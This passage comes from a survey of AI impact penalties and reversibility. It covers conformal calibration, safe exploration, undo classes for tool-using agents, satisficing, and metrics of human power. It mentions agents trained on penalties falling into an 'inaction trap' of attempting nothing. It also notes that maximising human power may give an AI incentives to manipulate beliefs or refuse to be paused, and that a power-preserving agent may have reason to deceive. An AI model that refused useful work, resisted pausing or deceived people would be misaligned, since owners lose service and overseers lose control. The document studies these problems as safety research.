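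The program starts with several thousand random states whose true answers are unknown. It picks the state where it estimates the learned set is most likely wrong, usually near the set's boundary, and runs the policy from there to find the true answer. It then updates the model and repeats. The program corrects its estimate of where the errors are with a conformal step on about 100 separate states, and stops when the remaining estimated errors are small.

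The guarantee is that, with about 90 per cent confidence, the final model misclassifies at most a stated share of new states. That share was 0.10 when two of the system's twelve dimensions varied, 0.17 with three and 0.21 with four. The conformal step contributes most of each share (0.08, 0.15 and 0.20 respectively). The program used at most about 220 simulated runs, including 40 to start the model, and sometimes reached that limit without finishing.

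Two older methods that Deglurkar and colleagues tested guarantee only that few states inside the set are unsafe. With sample sizes of up to 1,000, the stricter one achieved limits of 0.003 to 0.015 on the share of unsafe states. Comparing these limits with the new method's isn't quite fair, because the new method also limits the share of good states that the model leaves out, and it usually balanced the two errors better. A builder designing a penalty may still prefer the narrower guarantee with the tighter limit, because overlooking damage is the worse error there.

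This is the closest existing model for certifying whether a household robot can undo its actions. Because the simulator can start in any state, the sample includes states the robot would never have reached on its own, which removes the main weakness of calibrating on recordings. However, the certificate covers only one fixed policy, and a 30-step limit would miss a repair that takes 300 steps. The certificate also averages over uniformly drawn states, so it could hide errors on nearly all the states with a broken vase.

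### Adjusting caution after each harm

A builder can also set the strength of the penalty from the harm that the robot causes, without first working out how uncertain its distances are. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, propose a rule that adjusts one number after every decision. In most of their paper a larger number means bolder behaviour. With the sign reversed, so that a larger λ means more caution, the rule is

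λ ← λ + η(loss − α).

The loss lies between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the builder will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With η = 0.5 and α = 0.05, one harm with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.475. Each safe step lowers it by 0.025, so 19 safe steps undo the increase.

The rule needs no assumptions about how accurate the robot's predictions are or how the world changes. It does need a safe setting: if λ stays above some value λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps must be no higher than α. Driving agents that crash when they do nothing may have no such setting. Where one exists, the average loss after t steps is at most

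α + [(λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K] / t,

where λ₁ is the starting value. With λ₁ = 0, λ_safe = 5, η = 0.5 and K = 1, the extra term is 11/t. The limit is therefore 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 1,000.

This guarantee is sensible when harms are small and frequent. In a simulated factory, Lekeufack and colleagues used the rule to set the speed of a conveyor belt, and kept the share of failed grasps at the 5 per cent target while the robot still picked up many items. The guarantee is less suitable for irreversible harms, because the rule raises λ only after the damage. In a room with ten vases, a robot that exactly met a 5 per cent target would, on average, break one every 20 steps and have none left after 200. Long safe periods make the next breakage more likely, since λ keeps falling until something goes wrong.

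Setting α to zero stops λ from falling. In the same example, the limit on the average loss then means the robot can cause at most 11 harms in total. To rule out the first harm, the builder has to start at λ_safe, where the robot might do nothing useful.

The robot-navigation experiment by Lekeufack and colleagues shows both the benefit and the limit of controlling an average. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area, among pedestrians who followed recorded real paths, while keeping an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. When the rule adjusted the robot's caution at the fastest rate tried, the robot arrived in 16 seconds without a collision and averaged 3.6 metres, but came within 1.3 metres of somebody. When the adjustments were too small, the rule failed to prevent a collision. A robot that ignored people arrived in under 9 seconds but hit someone, and one with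 a fixed, very cautious setting never arrived. Another planner avoided conformal ranges around each person's predicted position. After wrong predictions these ranges could become infinite, and pedestrians sometimes walked into the stationary robot. These results all come from one recorded scene.

The experiment also suggests a better signal for a household robot. Its distance to a person shrinks before a collision, so λ can rise in time. A builder could likewise count passing within a few centimetres of a vase as a loss. This protects only against harms that have visible near misses, and someone has to define those near misses in advance.

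Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that uses n trial runs to choose λ before deployment. It keeps the expected loss of the next run below α if the average trial loss is no more than α − (1 − α)/n. To promise an expected rate of one breakage in 1,000 runs, a builder needs at least 999 simulated runs without any. The proof assumes that more caution never increases the loss, which is questionable given the pedestrians who walked into a stationary robot.

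In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* used the step-by-step rule to set the weight of an AUP-style penalty. One limitation listed in the paper is that this method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Why a penalty cannot train an agent alone

Too much pessimism can also ruin training, as when the SafeLife agent stopped moving at a high penalty weight. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) studied the extreme case with language-model agents and called the result the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. When the only training signal was a penalty for steps that caused errors, the success rate fell to about zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors was to attempt nothing. Adding a credit for progress rescued one of the three runs.

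An agent can fall into this trap even when the builder also rewards success. Li and Shi's training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If all the attempts fail, they receive the same task reward, so the agent learns only from the penalty. Rules unrelated to the task are particularly dangerous. In a simulated airline service desk, generic rules such as confirming before making a change led the agent to avoid risky actions altogether within a few rounds of training.

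A penalty worked well when Li and Shi kept the task reward as the main signal, gave credit for following the rules and started with a few demonstrations. On a benchmark of computer-administration tasks, violations fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. Task success was about 10 per cent with the penalty and 12 per cent without it, a difference within the variation between runs. Because both success rates were so low, it is unclear whether the penalty would reduce a capable agent's task success.

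These penalties came from fixed rules that a program could check exactly, whereas a reachability penalty depends on a learned estimate. Li and Shi also tested replacing the rules with a language model's own judgement of whether it had broken them. This critic caught every violation, but about 6 per cent of the violations it reported were false, and agents trained on it never succeeded at the task. The comparison is weak, because the average success rate with exact rules was only 0.33, and the spread suggests that only one run in three succeeded. The result is still directly relevant to choosing the quantile for a learned penalty, since a higher quantile catches more real damage but also penalises more harmless actions.

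## Choosing goals that can be reached and undone

An agent with an impact penalty can still do damage if the task reward outweighs the penalty. The builder can instead let the agent adopt a goal only if it can reach the goal and return within a set number of steps. This suits a robot that picks its own goals, such as which room to tidy next. There is no standard method for this, and the relevant work is spread across research on safe exploration, robots that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, language-model agents that use software tools, and agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum.

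### How much a short way back guarantees

Suppose the robot leaves a starting state s₀, pursues a goal and ends up in state s. Somebody then gives it a new task whose rewards are never negative. Let V be the optimal value function for that task. If the robot can certainly get back to s₀ in k steps, it can go back and then do whatever would have been best from the start. It collects at least zero on the way, and the delay multiplies the rest by γ^k. Therefore

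V(s) ≥ γ^k · V(s₀).

This holds for every non-negative reward function, so the builder doesn't have to guess the next task. With γ = 0.99, the robot loses at most 9.6 per cent of the starting state's value if the return takes 10 steps, 18 per cent if it takes 20 and 63 per cent if it takes 100.

When the length of the return is random, the same argument gives V(s) ≥ R(s;s₀) · V(s₀). The reachability of the start, R(s;s₀), is therefore the fraction of the start's value that the robot is guaranteed to keep, whatever the task. No better general guarantee is possible, because the two sides are equal for a task whose only reward is given once, for reaching s₀.

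The limit on changes in value that Turner and colleagues proved for AUP rests on the same reasoning, but it depends on the longer of the two journeys, while a limit on lost ability alone depends only on the return. Their limit is also an absolute amount, so if the start is worth 20 and the return takes 10 steps, it allows a loss of 9.6, while the proportional limit allows only 1.9. Turner and colleagues add that irreversible events often make it impossible to keep the starting state reachable. Once the robot has broken an egg, for example, it can't return to that state, and the guarantee falls to zero.

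The guarantee also weakens if the robot can incur losses on its way back. If it can lose up to m at each step, a k-step return can add a further loss of up to m(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), or 9.6 units for 10 steps with m = 1.

### Exploring only where there is a way home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) require an exploring agent to remain able to return home. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent following it, when recalled at a random time, can return to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its world. They prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

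They also show why some simpler definitions fail. One requires only that a way home exists. Suppose either only the left path or only the upper path leads back, with even odds, and the agent can't tell which. A way home exists in both cases, but no single plan works in both. Averaging the possible worlds into one is also unsafe. Suppose a door is either always open or always locked, again with even odds. In the averaged world it opens on half of all tries, so the agent expects to get through by trying repeatedly. A builder who averages the predictions of several distance models could make the same mistake.

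Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm uses the averaged world but subtracts an allowance for uncertainty at each transition, so the result is a proven lower limit on the chance of return. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the limit. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in entropy of its height map.

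| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

A return requirement more than doubled what the rover learned, because without one it soon got stuck in a crater. But requiring too high a probability of return limited learning. The rover learned almost five times as much with a required probability of 0.70 as with 0.98, and at 1.0 it could not explore at all. A constraint based on the averaged world without the allowance did as badly as no constraint. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter variant that requires a return within a fixed number of steps, but report no experiment with it.

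*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a rover that has to avoid dangerous slopes as well as keep a way back. A version that avoided the slopes but ignored the way back quickly reached a place with no safe path onwards. Another version considered only whether it could return, and its model treated every state as reachable, including the dangerous ones. The full method, which combined both requirements, explored over 80 per cent of the area the rover could safely reach.

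### A learned policy for going back

Both rover methods depend on a model of the terrain. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the robot instead learns the way back by trial and error. A forward policy learns the task, and a reset policy learns to return to the start. Before each forward action, the program checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If it is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, the robot can go further from the start.

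If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching the start and 0 otherwise, its undiscounted Q-value is the probability of a successful return. With discounting, the Q-value is the reachability of the start under that policy. In a deterministic world with γ = 0.99, a Q-value threshold of 0.82 therefore limits the return to about 20 steps.

One of their grids directly tests goal choice. It has two goals that the forward policy values equally, but the robot can leave only one. The reset policy kept the robot out of the goal that would have trapped it. In another grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method earned the same final reward as ordinary training and needed half as many manual resets.

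Eysenbach and colleagues trained several reset Q-networks and compared more and less pessimistic rules for combining them. In the grid, the agent explored efficiently only when the program required every network to rate an action below the threshold before cancelling it. When one low rating was enough to cancel an action, the agent failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. In continuous tasks, the choice of rule made little difference.

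The method has two limitations that matter for a household robot. The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed out of reach.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tests this kind of method in simulated worlds with adjustable levels of irreversibility. A program identifies traps by saving the simulator's state and searching for a way back, but it could miss one, so its labels aren't proofs. In a navigation task at the highest level of irreversibility, Leave no Trace agents ended almost every run trapped, while none did in a world with the same layout but escapable traps. The test is harsh because it removes the manual resets that Leave no Trace was designed to request as a last resort.

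Small risks also accumulate. If each step carries a 0.1 per cent chance of falling into a trap, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of still being free after 1,000 steps and less than 1 per cent after 5,000.

Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shield that learns to estimate the chance of return and overrides the agent when the estimate is too low. Each cell below gives the share of runs that ended in the trap, followed by the share that completed the task.

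| Irreversibility setting | No shield | Learned shield | Shield using the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63%, 25% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.50 | 85%, 0% | 21%, 0% | 0%, 54% |
| 0.75 | 89%, 0% | 88%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The learned shield worked well against small traps and hardly at all against large ones. Even with the true labels, the agent avoided the largest traps only by never reaching the goal, although a path to it existed.

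In a second task, a cube was already sliding towards the edge of a table. The learned estimate predicted most falls accurately, but at a setting of 0.8 the cube fell in 95 per cent of runs, with either shield or with no shield, because the robot arm couldn't get in front of it. This is a good reason to check a goal before the robot sets out, while it can still choose another.

### Inferring reversibility from the order of events

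Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that judging whether an action is reversible requires a working knowledge of physics, which a standard reinforcement-learning agent lacks. Some methods instead estimate reversibility from the order of recorded events. For example, recordings often show a whole vase becoming a broken one, and rarely the reverse.

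*Learning the Arrow of Time* trains a network h that gives each state a number, so that the number tends to rise as time passes. In one version, training maximises the average over recorded transitions of

[h(s′) − h(s)] − λ · [h(s′) − h(s)]².

The first term rewards increases, and the second keeps them from growing without limit. Suppose there are only two states, and p is the share of recorded moves between them that go from the first to the second. The best increase from the first to the second is then (2p − 1)/(2λ). This is zero when moves in the two directions are equally common, and largest when no recorded moves go back.

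In a small grid with vases, h jumped whenever the agent broke a vase and stayed level while the agent only moved around. The jumps were similar in size, so h was in effect a count of broken vases. A penalty on increases in h would therefore be about as large for the tenth broken vase as for the first, unlike a penalty based on relative reachability with equal weights.

The method has weaknesses too. When the researchers added a clock to the state, h also rose as the clock advanced. Recordings of someone who repairs pottery could teach the network that broken vases tend to become whole, so the researchers use random actions, which explore complicated environments poorly. The method also needs an environment in which some processes run mainly in one direction. For a simulated car on a hill, h was informative only when the simulation included friction.

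*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a classifier to put pairs of events from the same trajectory in chronological order. A score near 1 means one event almost always comes first, so the change is probably irreversible, while a score near 0.5 means the agent can probably go back and forth. In synthetic tasks, agents that used this score learned never to fail and caused no side effects.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this approach for applying one threshold to every situation and for comparing events only within a fixed time window, which misses returns that take longer. Its own measure estimates how readily the agent can return within K steps, and the builder can change K without retraining. This measure is closer to a return distance, but in Shaik and Venkataraman's tests, agents using it also fell into traps as irreversibility increased.

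Using the order of events has another problem. Once an object has come to rest on the floor out of reach, each state is the same as the one before it, so the classifier can't distinguish this from an object resting harmlessly on a table, although it might still have recognised the fall. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) avoids this problem by asking a person to label whether states are irreversible and training a classifier on those labels, but the labelling takes that person's time.

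| Method | What it estimates | Does it count the steps back? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-safe exploration | Chance of getting home when recalled | Only in an untested variant | Needs a model of the possible worlds |
| Learned reset policy | Value of the reset policy | Yes, if the builder discounts a reward for arrival | Learns about traps by falling into them |
| Arrow of time | How strongly changes run one way | No | Clocks and unusual recordings mislead it |
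| Order of events | Chance that one event comes first | No | Can't recognise a trap in which nothing moves |

Only the reset policy and the learned distances from earlier sections give numbers that can be compared with a budget measured in steps. The value of h doesn't measure the number of steps, because it can stay the same whether the agent takes one step or walks 300 steps along a corridor. The methods based on order could still serve as a second check, because they might flag a breakage that a distance model wrongly rates as easy to undo.

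### Undoing the actions of language-model agents

Agents based on language models edit files, send messages and change bookings. Nobody can list every state of the systems they affect, so recent work classifies individual actions. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) separate actions that change nothing from those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those it can't repair. For example, an agent can compensate for booking a ticket by cancelling it for a fee, but it can't reverse a settled payment. They argue that an agent's past actions limit how far it can adapt to new instructions, and that better planning can't remove this limit.

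In their experiments, the user changed the instructions partway through a task. An agent that went back only to the first conflicting action did about as well as one that restarted from scratch, and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools were simulated, and the researchers had labelled each one with its class, so the experiments do not show how well real actions can be undone.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. An action counts as exactly restorable only if the agent can access a full record of the earlier state, has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition because people may already have read it.

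They drafted classes for 536 tools and judged that 62 per cent of the tools had no effect. When one of them reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI, the new ratings matched the drafts in 75 cases and were more severe in 67. The labels are therefore quite uncertain, partly because it is unclear whether to count effects such as an automatic notification.

In their recovery tests, how much an undo restored also depended on the circumstances. In Git, a system that records versions of files, undoing an ordinary commit restored everything they measured, but undoing a commit made during a merge lost the record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

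Returning to an earlier state can itself do damage. In all eight tests where someone else edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the other person's work. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that had since been added, although the database then looked just as it had at the start. Going back took a single command, so the short return distance would have made these actions look safe. In the Sushi world, the starting-state baseline also gave the robot a reason to take the dish away before a person could eat it.

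A better target is the inaction baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. Waghmare and Sufi's three-way merge comes close to this for text files. It removed only the agent's edit when that edit and the other one were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they overlapped.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1. A person first records which tools can undo which others, with a weight for confidence and a deduction for losses such as fees. The program then works backwards to find a sequence of undoing steps, and the action gets the score of the weakest step. If there is no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.8, the program blocks the action. A cancellation with full confidence but a loss of 0.3 would score 0.7, so the program would block any action that relied on it to be undone.

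This score doesn't fall as the way back gets longer. If five undoing steps each had an independent 0.9 chance of working, the weakest step would score 0.9, but the whole sequence would work only 59 per cent of the time. The program also never runs the sequence to see whether it works.

Blocking actions had mixed effects on task reward. Average reward rose in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of six models improved on airline tasks, but one model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Kang and colleagues point out that task reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm, so these results are better evidence about the method's drawbacks than about its benefits.

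### Goals the agent has already visited

The simplest restriction is to allow only goals that the agent has visited. This excludes impossible states without needing a separate network to reject them. It doesn't exclude states the agent can no longer reach, such as any state with the blue vase whole after that vase has broken.

A past visit to a state is also no evidence that the robot can return from it. The robot may have visited "vase broken" many times in simulation without being able to repair the vase. A stricter rule allows only goals that the robot has both reached and returned from, with the objects around it restored to their earlier condition. But 20 successful round trips without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure assumes independent trips under unchanged conditions, and a household robot's surroundings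 change.

### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

An agent with a restricted list of goals still tries to get as much as possible from whichever goal it adopts. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, studies agents whose goal is to make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen value, which the project calls an aspiration.

The method calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy can achieve. If the agent's model of the world is correct, some policy meets the target in expectation if and only if the target lies between these limits. In one of the project's examples, an agent can walk to a market and buy either three or six apples, or stay at home and get none. If its target is three, it can buy three, or toss a coin to decide between staying at home and buying six, which also gives an average of three.

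The second policy is harmless with apples but could be disastrous in other tasks. SatisfIA's researchers describe an agent that must restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet the target on average by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect.

Their algorithm avoids always choosing extremes. At each step the agent picks one action whose expected result is at or below the target and another whose expected result is at or above it. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target, and then adjusts the target for the next state. Many pairs of actions meet these conditions, so the designer can add other criteria, such as limiting impact. For example, the designer could have the agent prefer actions with a short return distance. A maximising agent could do this only when several options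 were tied for best.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several quantities at once, without combining them into a single score. A builder could ask for an average task value between 9 and 11 and an average reachability of the start of at least 0.82. But the average is weak protection against permanent damage, because the agent would meet the second condition with an 82 per cent chance of being back at the start and an 18 per cent chance of never returning.

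### A choice among three goals

Suppose the household robot may choose only goals that take at most 20 steps to reach and at most 20 steps to return from. It has three candidates: straightening some books in the hall (goal A), gluing down a loose tile (goal B), and fetching a lamp from a storeroom it has never entered (goal C). The upper bounds on these step counts come from one of the methods for setting pessimism.

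| Goal | Value | Steps there | Steps back | Within both budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | At most 8 | At most 12 | Yes |
| B | 14 | 6 | No way back | No |
| C | 12 | Estimated 5, at most 60 | Estimated 5, at most 90 | No |

A robot that considers only value chooses B and can never return to the starting state. One that uses the point estimates rejects B and chooses C. One that follows the cautious rule uses the upper bounds, so it chooses A.

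With γ = 0.99, the return-distance bound guarantees that after goal A the robot keeps at least 89 per cent of the start's value for any non-negative reward. After goal C it keeps at least 95 per cent if the estimate of 5 steps is right, but the guarantee drops to 40 per cent if the return takes 90 steps. The bound gives no guarantee after goal B.

A penalty could lead to the same choice. If the robot subtracts β times the largest possible share of lost value, the scores are 10 − 0.11β for A, 14 − β for B and 12 − 0.60β for C. The robot chooses A when β is above about 4.5. If someone mistakenly set the value of B at 1,000, however, β would have to exceed 1,100 to stop the robot from choosing B. The budget would rule out B at any value, but it would also rule out breaking eggs for an omelette, so the builder needs a way for a person to approve necessary irreversible goals.

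Aspirations don't replace the budget. If the target value is 12 and there is no budget, the robot could toss a coin to choose between A and B, and would glue down the tile half the time. It should first remove the goals that fail the budget, then aim for a target that the remaining goals can meet.

The builder must also decide which point the robot should be able to return to. If the robot measures the distance back only to where it chose its latest goal, then after ten goals, each 10 steps from the last, it could be 100 steps from its original start, and the possible loss would have grown from 9.6 to 63 per cent. The program should therefore check the distance back to the original start every time, adjusted for what other people have changed since.

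### What the cautious rule costs

The robot may never try anything new. Goal C could be 5 steps away, but if the robot never goes there, it gets no evidence to lower the upper bounds of 60 and 90. It will then keep choosing A and give up 2 units of value each time.

The robot can sometimes learn about a place without entering it. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grids, the agent first ruled out a move because it knew of no return path, then judged the move safe after seeing more of the map. A household robot could likewise look into the storeroom from the doorway. It could also choose goals slightly beyond the area it knows, provided their upper bounds fit the budget. Neither approach helps if the robot can find out whether a door locks behind it only by going through. The builder would have to test that in simulation or with a person present.

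The robot can also do great harm on the way to a nearby goal. Goal A is only 8 steps away, but the shortest route may run through a vase. If the program compares only the robot's position before and after, it will still find a return distance of 12 steps, even if the vase is broken. The check has to use the full state at arrival, including the condition of the vase.

Some harm doesn't appear in the final state. Suppose the robot unplugs someone's oxygen machine to use the socket, then plugs it back in before it reaches the hall. If the state description covers plugs and furniture but not the person's health, nothing seems to have changed. Even with a complete description, the return-distance bound wouldn't count harm done on the outward journey, because it covers only what the robot can still achieve from the state where it ends up.

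## What a small penalty leaves unprotected

Even if the robot knows every step distance exactly, a small penalty shows only that it has kept nearly all of its own abilities, under the builder's chosen description of the world. The people in the house may still have lost something that matters to them. On AXRP, Krakovna warned that an impact measure that seems to work could create a false sense of security and lead designers to leave out safeguards that would have done more good.

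### Whose abilities the penalty measures

Suppose the robot changes the code on the front door and remembers the new one. It can change the code back in 2 steps, so with γ = 0.99 no state has become more than 2 per cent less reachable, and the relative reachability penalty is at most 0.02. The owner used to get from the doorstep to the hall in 5 steps and now can't get in at all, so the hall's reachability for the owner has fallen from 0.95 to 0. The penalty doesn't include this loss because the robot could open the door, so every state with the owner indoors still counts as reachable, whether or not the robot would ever let the owner in.

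The mismatch can also make the robot too careful. A robot that wears out its gripper loses many abilities and incurs a large penalty, even though the owner could replace the gripper in a day.

The best defence of measuring impact by the agent's own abilities is that the agent can estimate them without a model of any person. In the discussion under *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), Turner argued that AUP penalises behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people, so the agent doesn't obstruct them, though it doesn't try to help them either. This is plausible for an agent that seizes a power grid, because its own abilities would grow enormously. The defence doesn't cover a robot that changes a door code, because doing so hardly affects the robot's abilities.

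Naiff and Goel summarise a related objection from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that a penalty on increases in the agent's own abilities need not restrain other agents it creates. They point out that the objection doesn't apply to a penalty on losses alone, or to a measure based on features of the world. But a penalty on losses alone can fail to prevent great damage, because an agent that gains enough power can do that damage and still keep its ability to achieve its goals.

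### Measuring other people's options

A builder can instead measure the options of the people affected. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, 2021) describes an agent that learns to maximise the number of states another agent can reach, without knowing that agent's goals. It might open a door for the other agent. In three environments where the other agent needed help to succeed, this agent did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. The result supports measuring someone else's options, but the experiments tested giving help, not avoiding damage, and both agents were artificial.

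Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, have an AI system increase human power, which they measure roughly by the number of goals that people can attain. The system considers a wide range of possible goals and forms no beliefs about which ones people actually have. In a later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a person's capability C for a goal is 1 once the person has attained it. Before then, unless the process has ended,

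C(s) = γ · E[C(s′)].

This resembles the one-step calculation of reachability, but without the assumption that the robot acts as helpfully as possible. The average uses a model of how the person would pursue the goal, together with what the robot and other people would actually do. After the door code changes, the owner's capability for getting into the hall is zero unless the robot would open the door.

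The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g²,

where the sum runs over all possible goals g. Squaring rewards reliability. Two goals that the person can attain for certain, ignoring delay, give 1 bit of power, while four goals with an even chance each give 0.

The logarithm also solves the problem of the tenth vase. Suppose a person can break vases but not mend them, and each possible combination of whole and broken vases is a goal. With k vases whole, the person can attain 2^k goals, so if delay doesn't count, the person has k bits of power. Each breakage therefore removes exactly 1 bit of power, whether it is the first or the tenth, whereas under relative reachability with equal weights the penalty halved with each breakage.

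To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to those with little power. With their inequality setting at 1, it is

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−I_h),

where the sum runs over people h. If two people can each attain 4 goals, they have 2 bits each and P is 1. If one can attain 16 goals and the other only 1, they still have 4 bits between them, but P falls to about −0.09. A robot can't make up for locking one person out by giving another person more rooms to use.

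These results are theoretical, and the 2026 paper leaves tests of the approach to a companion paper. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that maximising human power can create unwelcome incentives, such as to manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes to refuse to be paused. A builder who only wants to limit damage could use the same capability scores in a penalty and count only losses from the baseline, since penalising gains as well would discourage the robot from helping anyone. That penalty would depend on the model of human behaviour. If the owner is wrongly modelled as unable to climb stairs, the robot incurs no penalty for blocking the stairs.

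### When two states count as the same

No robot restores a room exactly, because the air molecules don't return to their earlier positions. The builder therefore has to choose a description that ignores some differences, and *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) uses a bucket of water to show how much depends on that choice. A robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool, and on the way it would kick in a bucket of water whose balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The table gives Armstrong's three cases, with made-up return distances and the resulting unreachability penalty at γ = 0.99.

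| What people care about | How the robot could restore it | Return distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rough amount of water | Refill the bucket from the pool | 5 steps | 0.05 |
| The exact balance of salts | Prepare the mixture again | 300 steps | 0.95 |
| This particular water, from a late husband's last bath | It can't | Infinite | 1 |

The robot does the same thing in all three cases. It can't solve the problem by always walking round the bucket, because nearly every action irreversibly changes some detail that somebody could care about, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

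Turner answered in the comments that AUP hardly depends on literal reversibility. He argued that kicking the bucket would change most auxiliary values, so the robot would walk around it and lose little. Armstrong replied that a robot must sometimes kick the bucket, and that only human preferences distinguish those occasions from the ones when it should not.

Michael Cohen suggested that the cost of replacement could do this without any information about preferences. For most reward functions, a new bucket with the same salts is as good as the old one, so the penalty should roughly match the cost of preparing the new one. This works for the amount of water and the balance of salts, but not for the bathwater, which is easy to replace for everyone except the bereaved owner.

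Krakovna thought the disagreement between Turner and Armstrong depended on whether the auxiliary rewards contain information about what people want. If they do, the two have little to disagree about, but without that information the penalty can't distinguish a precious bucket from a worthless one. Krakovna would express the value of the bucket's contents through weights on states, and would lower the weight of the whole penalty if, for example, the robot had to put out a fire across the pool. Armstrong agreed that a low-impact agent needs to know some human preferences but not all of them.

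Balogh (2026) proves a related theorem in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, which states that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, relabelling which outcomes harm that person doesn't change what the learner learns. The theorem concerns an agent that maximises its own reward, but the reasoning extends to a penalty whose formula ignores what people value. For example, swapping the labels "precious" and "worthless" on two physically identical buckets doesn't change any of the distances, so the penalties stay the same.

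### Turner's case against measuring the world's state

Turner thinks the dispute about buckets starts from the wrong question, because impact happens to agents, not to the world. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously without affecting anyone's prospects. A $20,000 bonus, by contrast, feels just as important to a person who doesn't know what anything is made of. Turner concludes that an event matters to people when it changes how well they can get what they want.

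One commenter, riceissa, objected that an AI system would then need a detailed understanding of human values to recognise high impact, and that without it the system would either do nothing or make many mistakes. Matthew Barnett replied that a slightly wrong reward may be good enough for measuring impact even when maximising it would be disastrous. He cited the finding that AUP tends to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct reward even when the designers left it out of the auxiliary set. This reply is weaker in the bucket example, where ordinary auxiliary rewards would probably not protect the bathwater.

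John Wentworth raised the harder problem that people's values refer to things in their own picture of the world, some of which don't exist. If someone wants to make ghosts happy, an agent that preserves their ability to believe the ghosts are happy has a reason to deceive them, while one that tries to preserve their ability to make real ghosts happy has nothing to measure. Turner accepted the point and added that if a driver is heading for a cliff, an agent that protects the driver's estimate of the future would distract them from noticing the danger. Turner said the theory wasn't precise enough to serve as an explicit objective, and that AUP avoids the difficulty by limiting the agent's power instead.

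Under Turner's argument, a builder still has to make a difficult choice, but the choice is which auxiliary rewards to use rather than how to describe states.

### How much the designer has to know about people

Krakovna said on AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still separating states that people would value differently. If the owner prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, but it can ignore the positions of molecules. Krakovna hoped to use features that a household robot learns anyway while doing tasks for people, but had not tried this.

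Keeping only the large-scale features would not work. Naiff and Goel describe an AI system that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass.

They nevertheless give several reasons why learning what counts as impact should be easier than learning human values in full. The measure has to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions, because it only has to steer the agent away from the rest. Overestimating impact is safer than underestimating it. A feature that nobody values for itself can still serve as a warning. For example, anything that made the Moon disappear would also affect things people care about. And people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it has a large impact.

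Naiff and Goel suggest handling the remaining disagreements by treating an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so. This becomes very restrictive in large groups. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless action, at least one would object 63 per cent of the time.

### Abilities that survive chaos

Naiff and Goel point out that in a chaotic world, even lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can change when a child is conceived and so who is born. After that, no action can reach the exact states that would have followed if the finger had stayed still.

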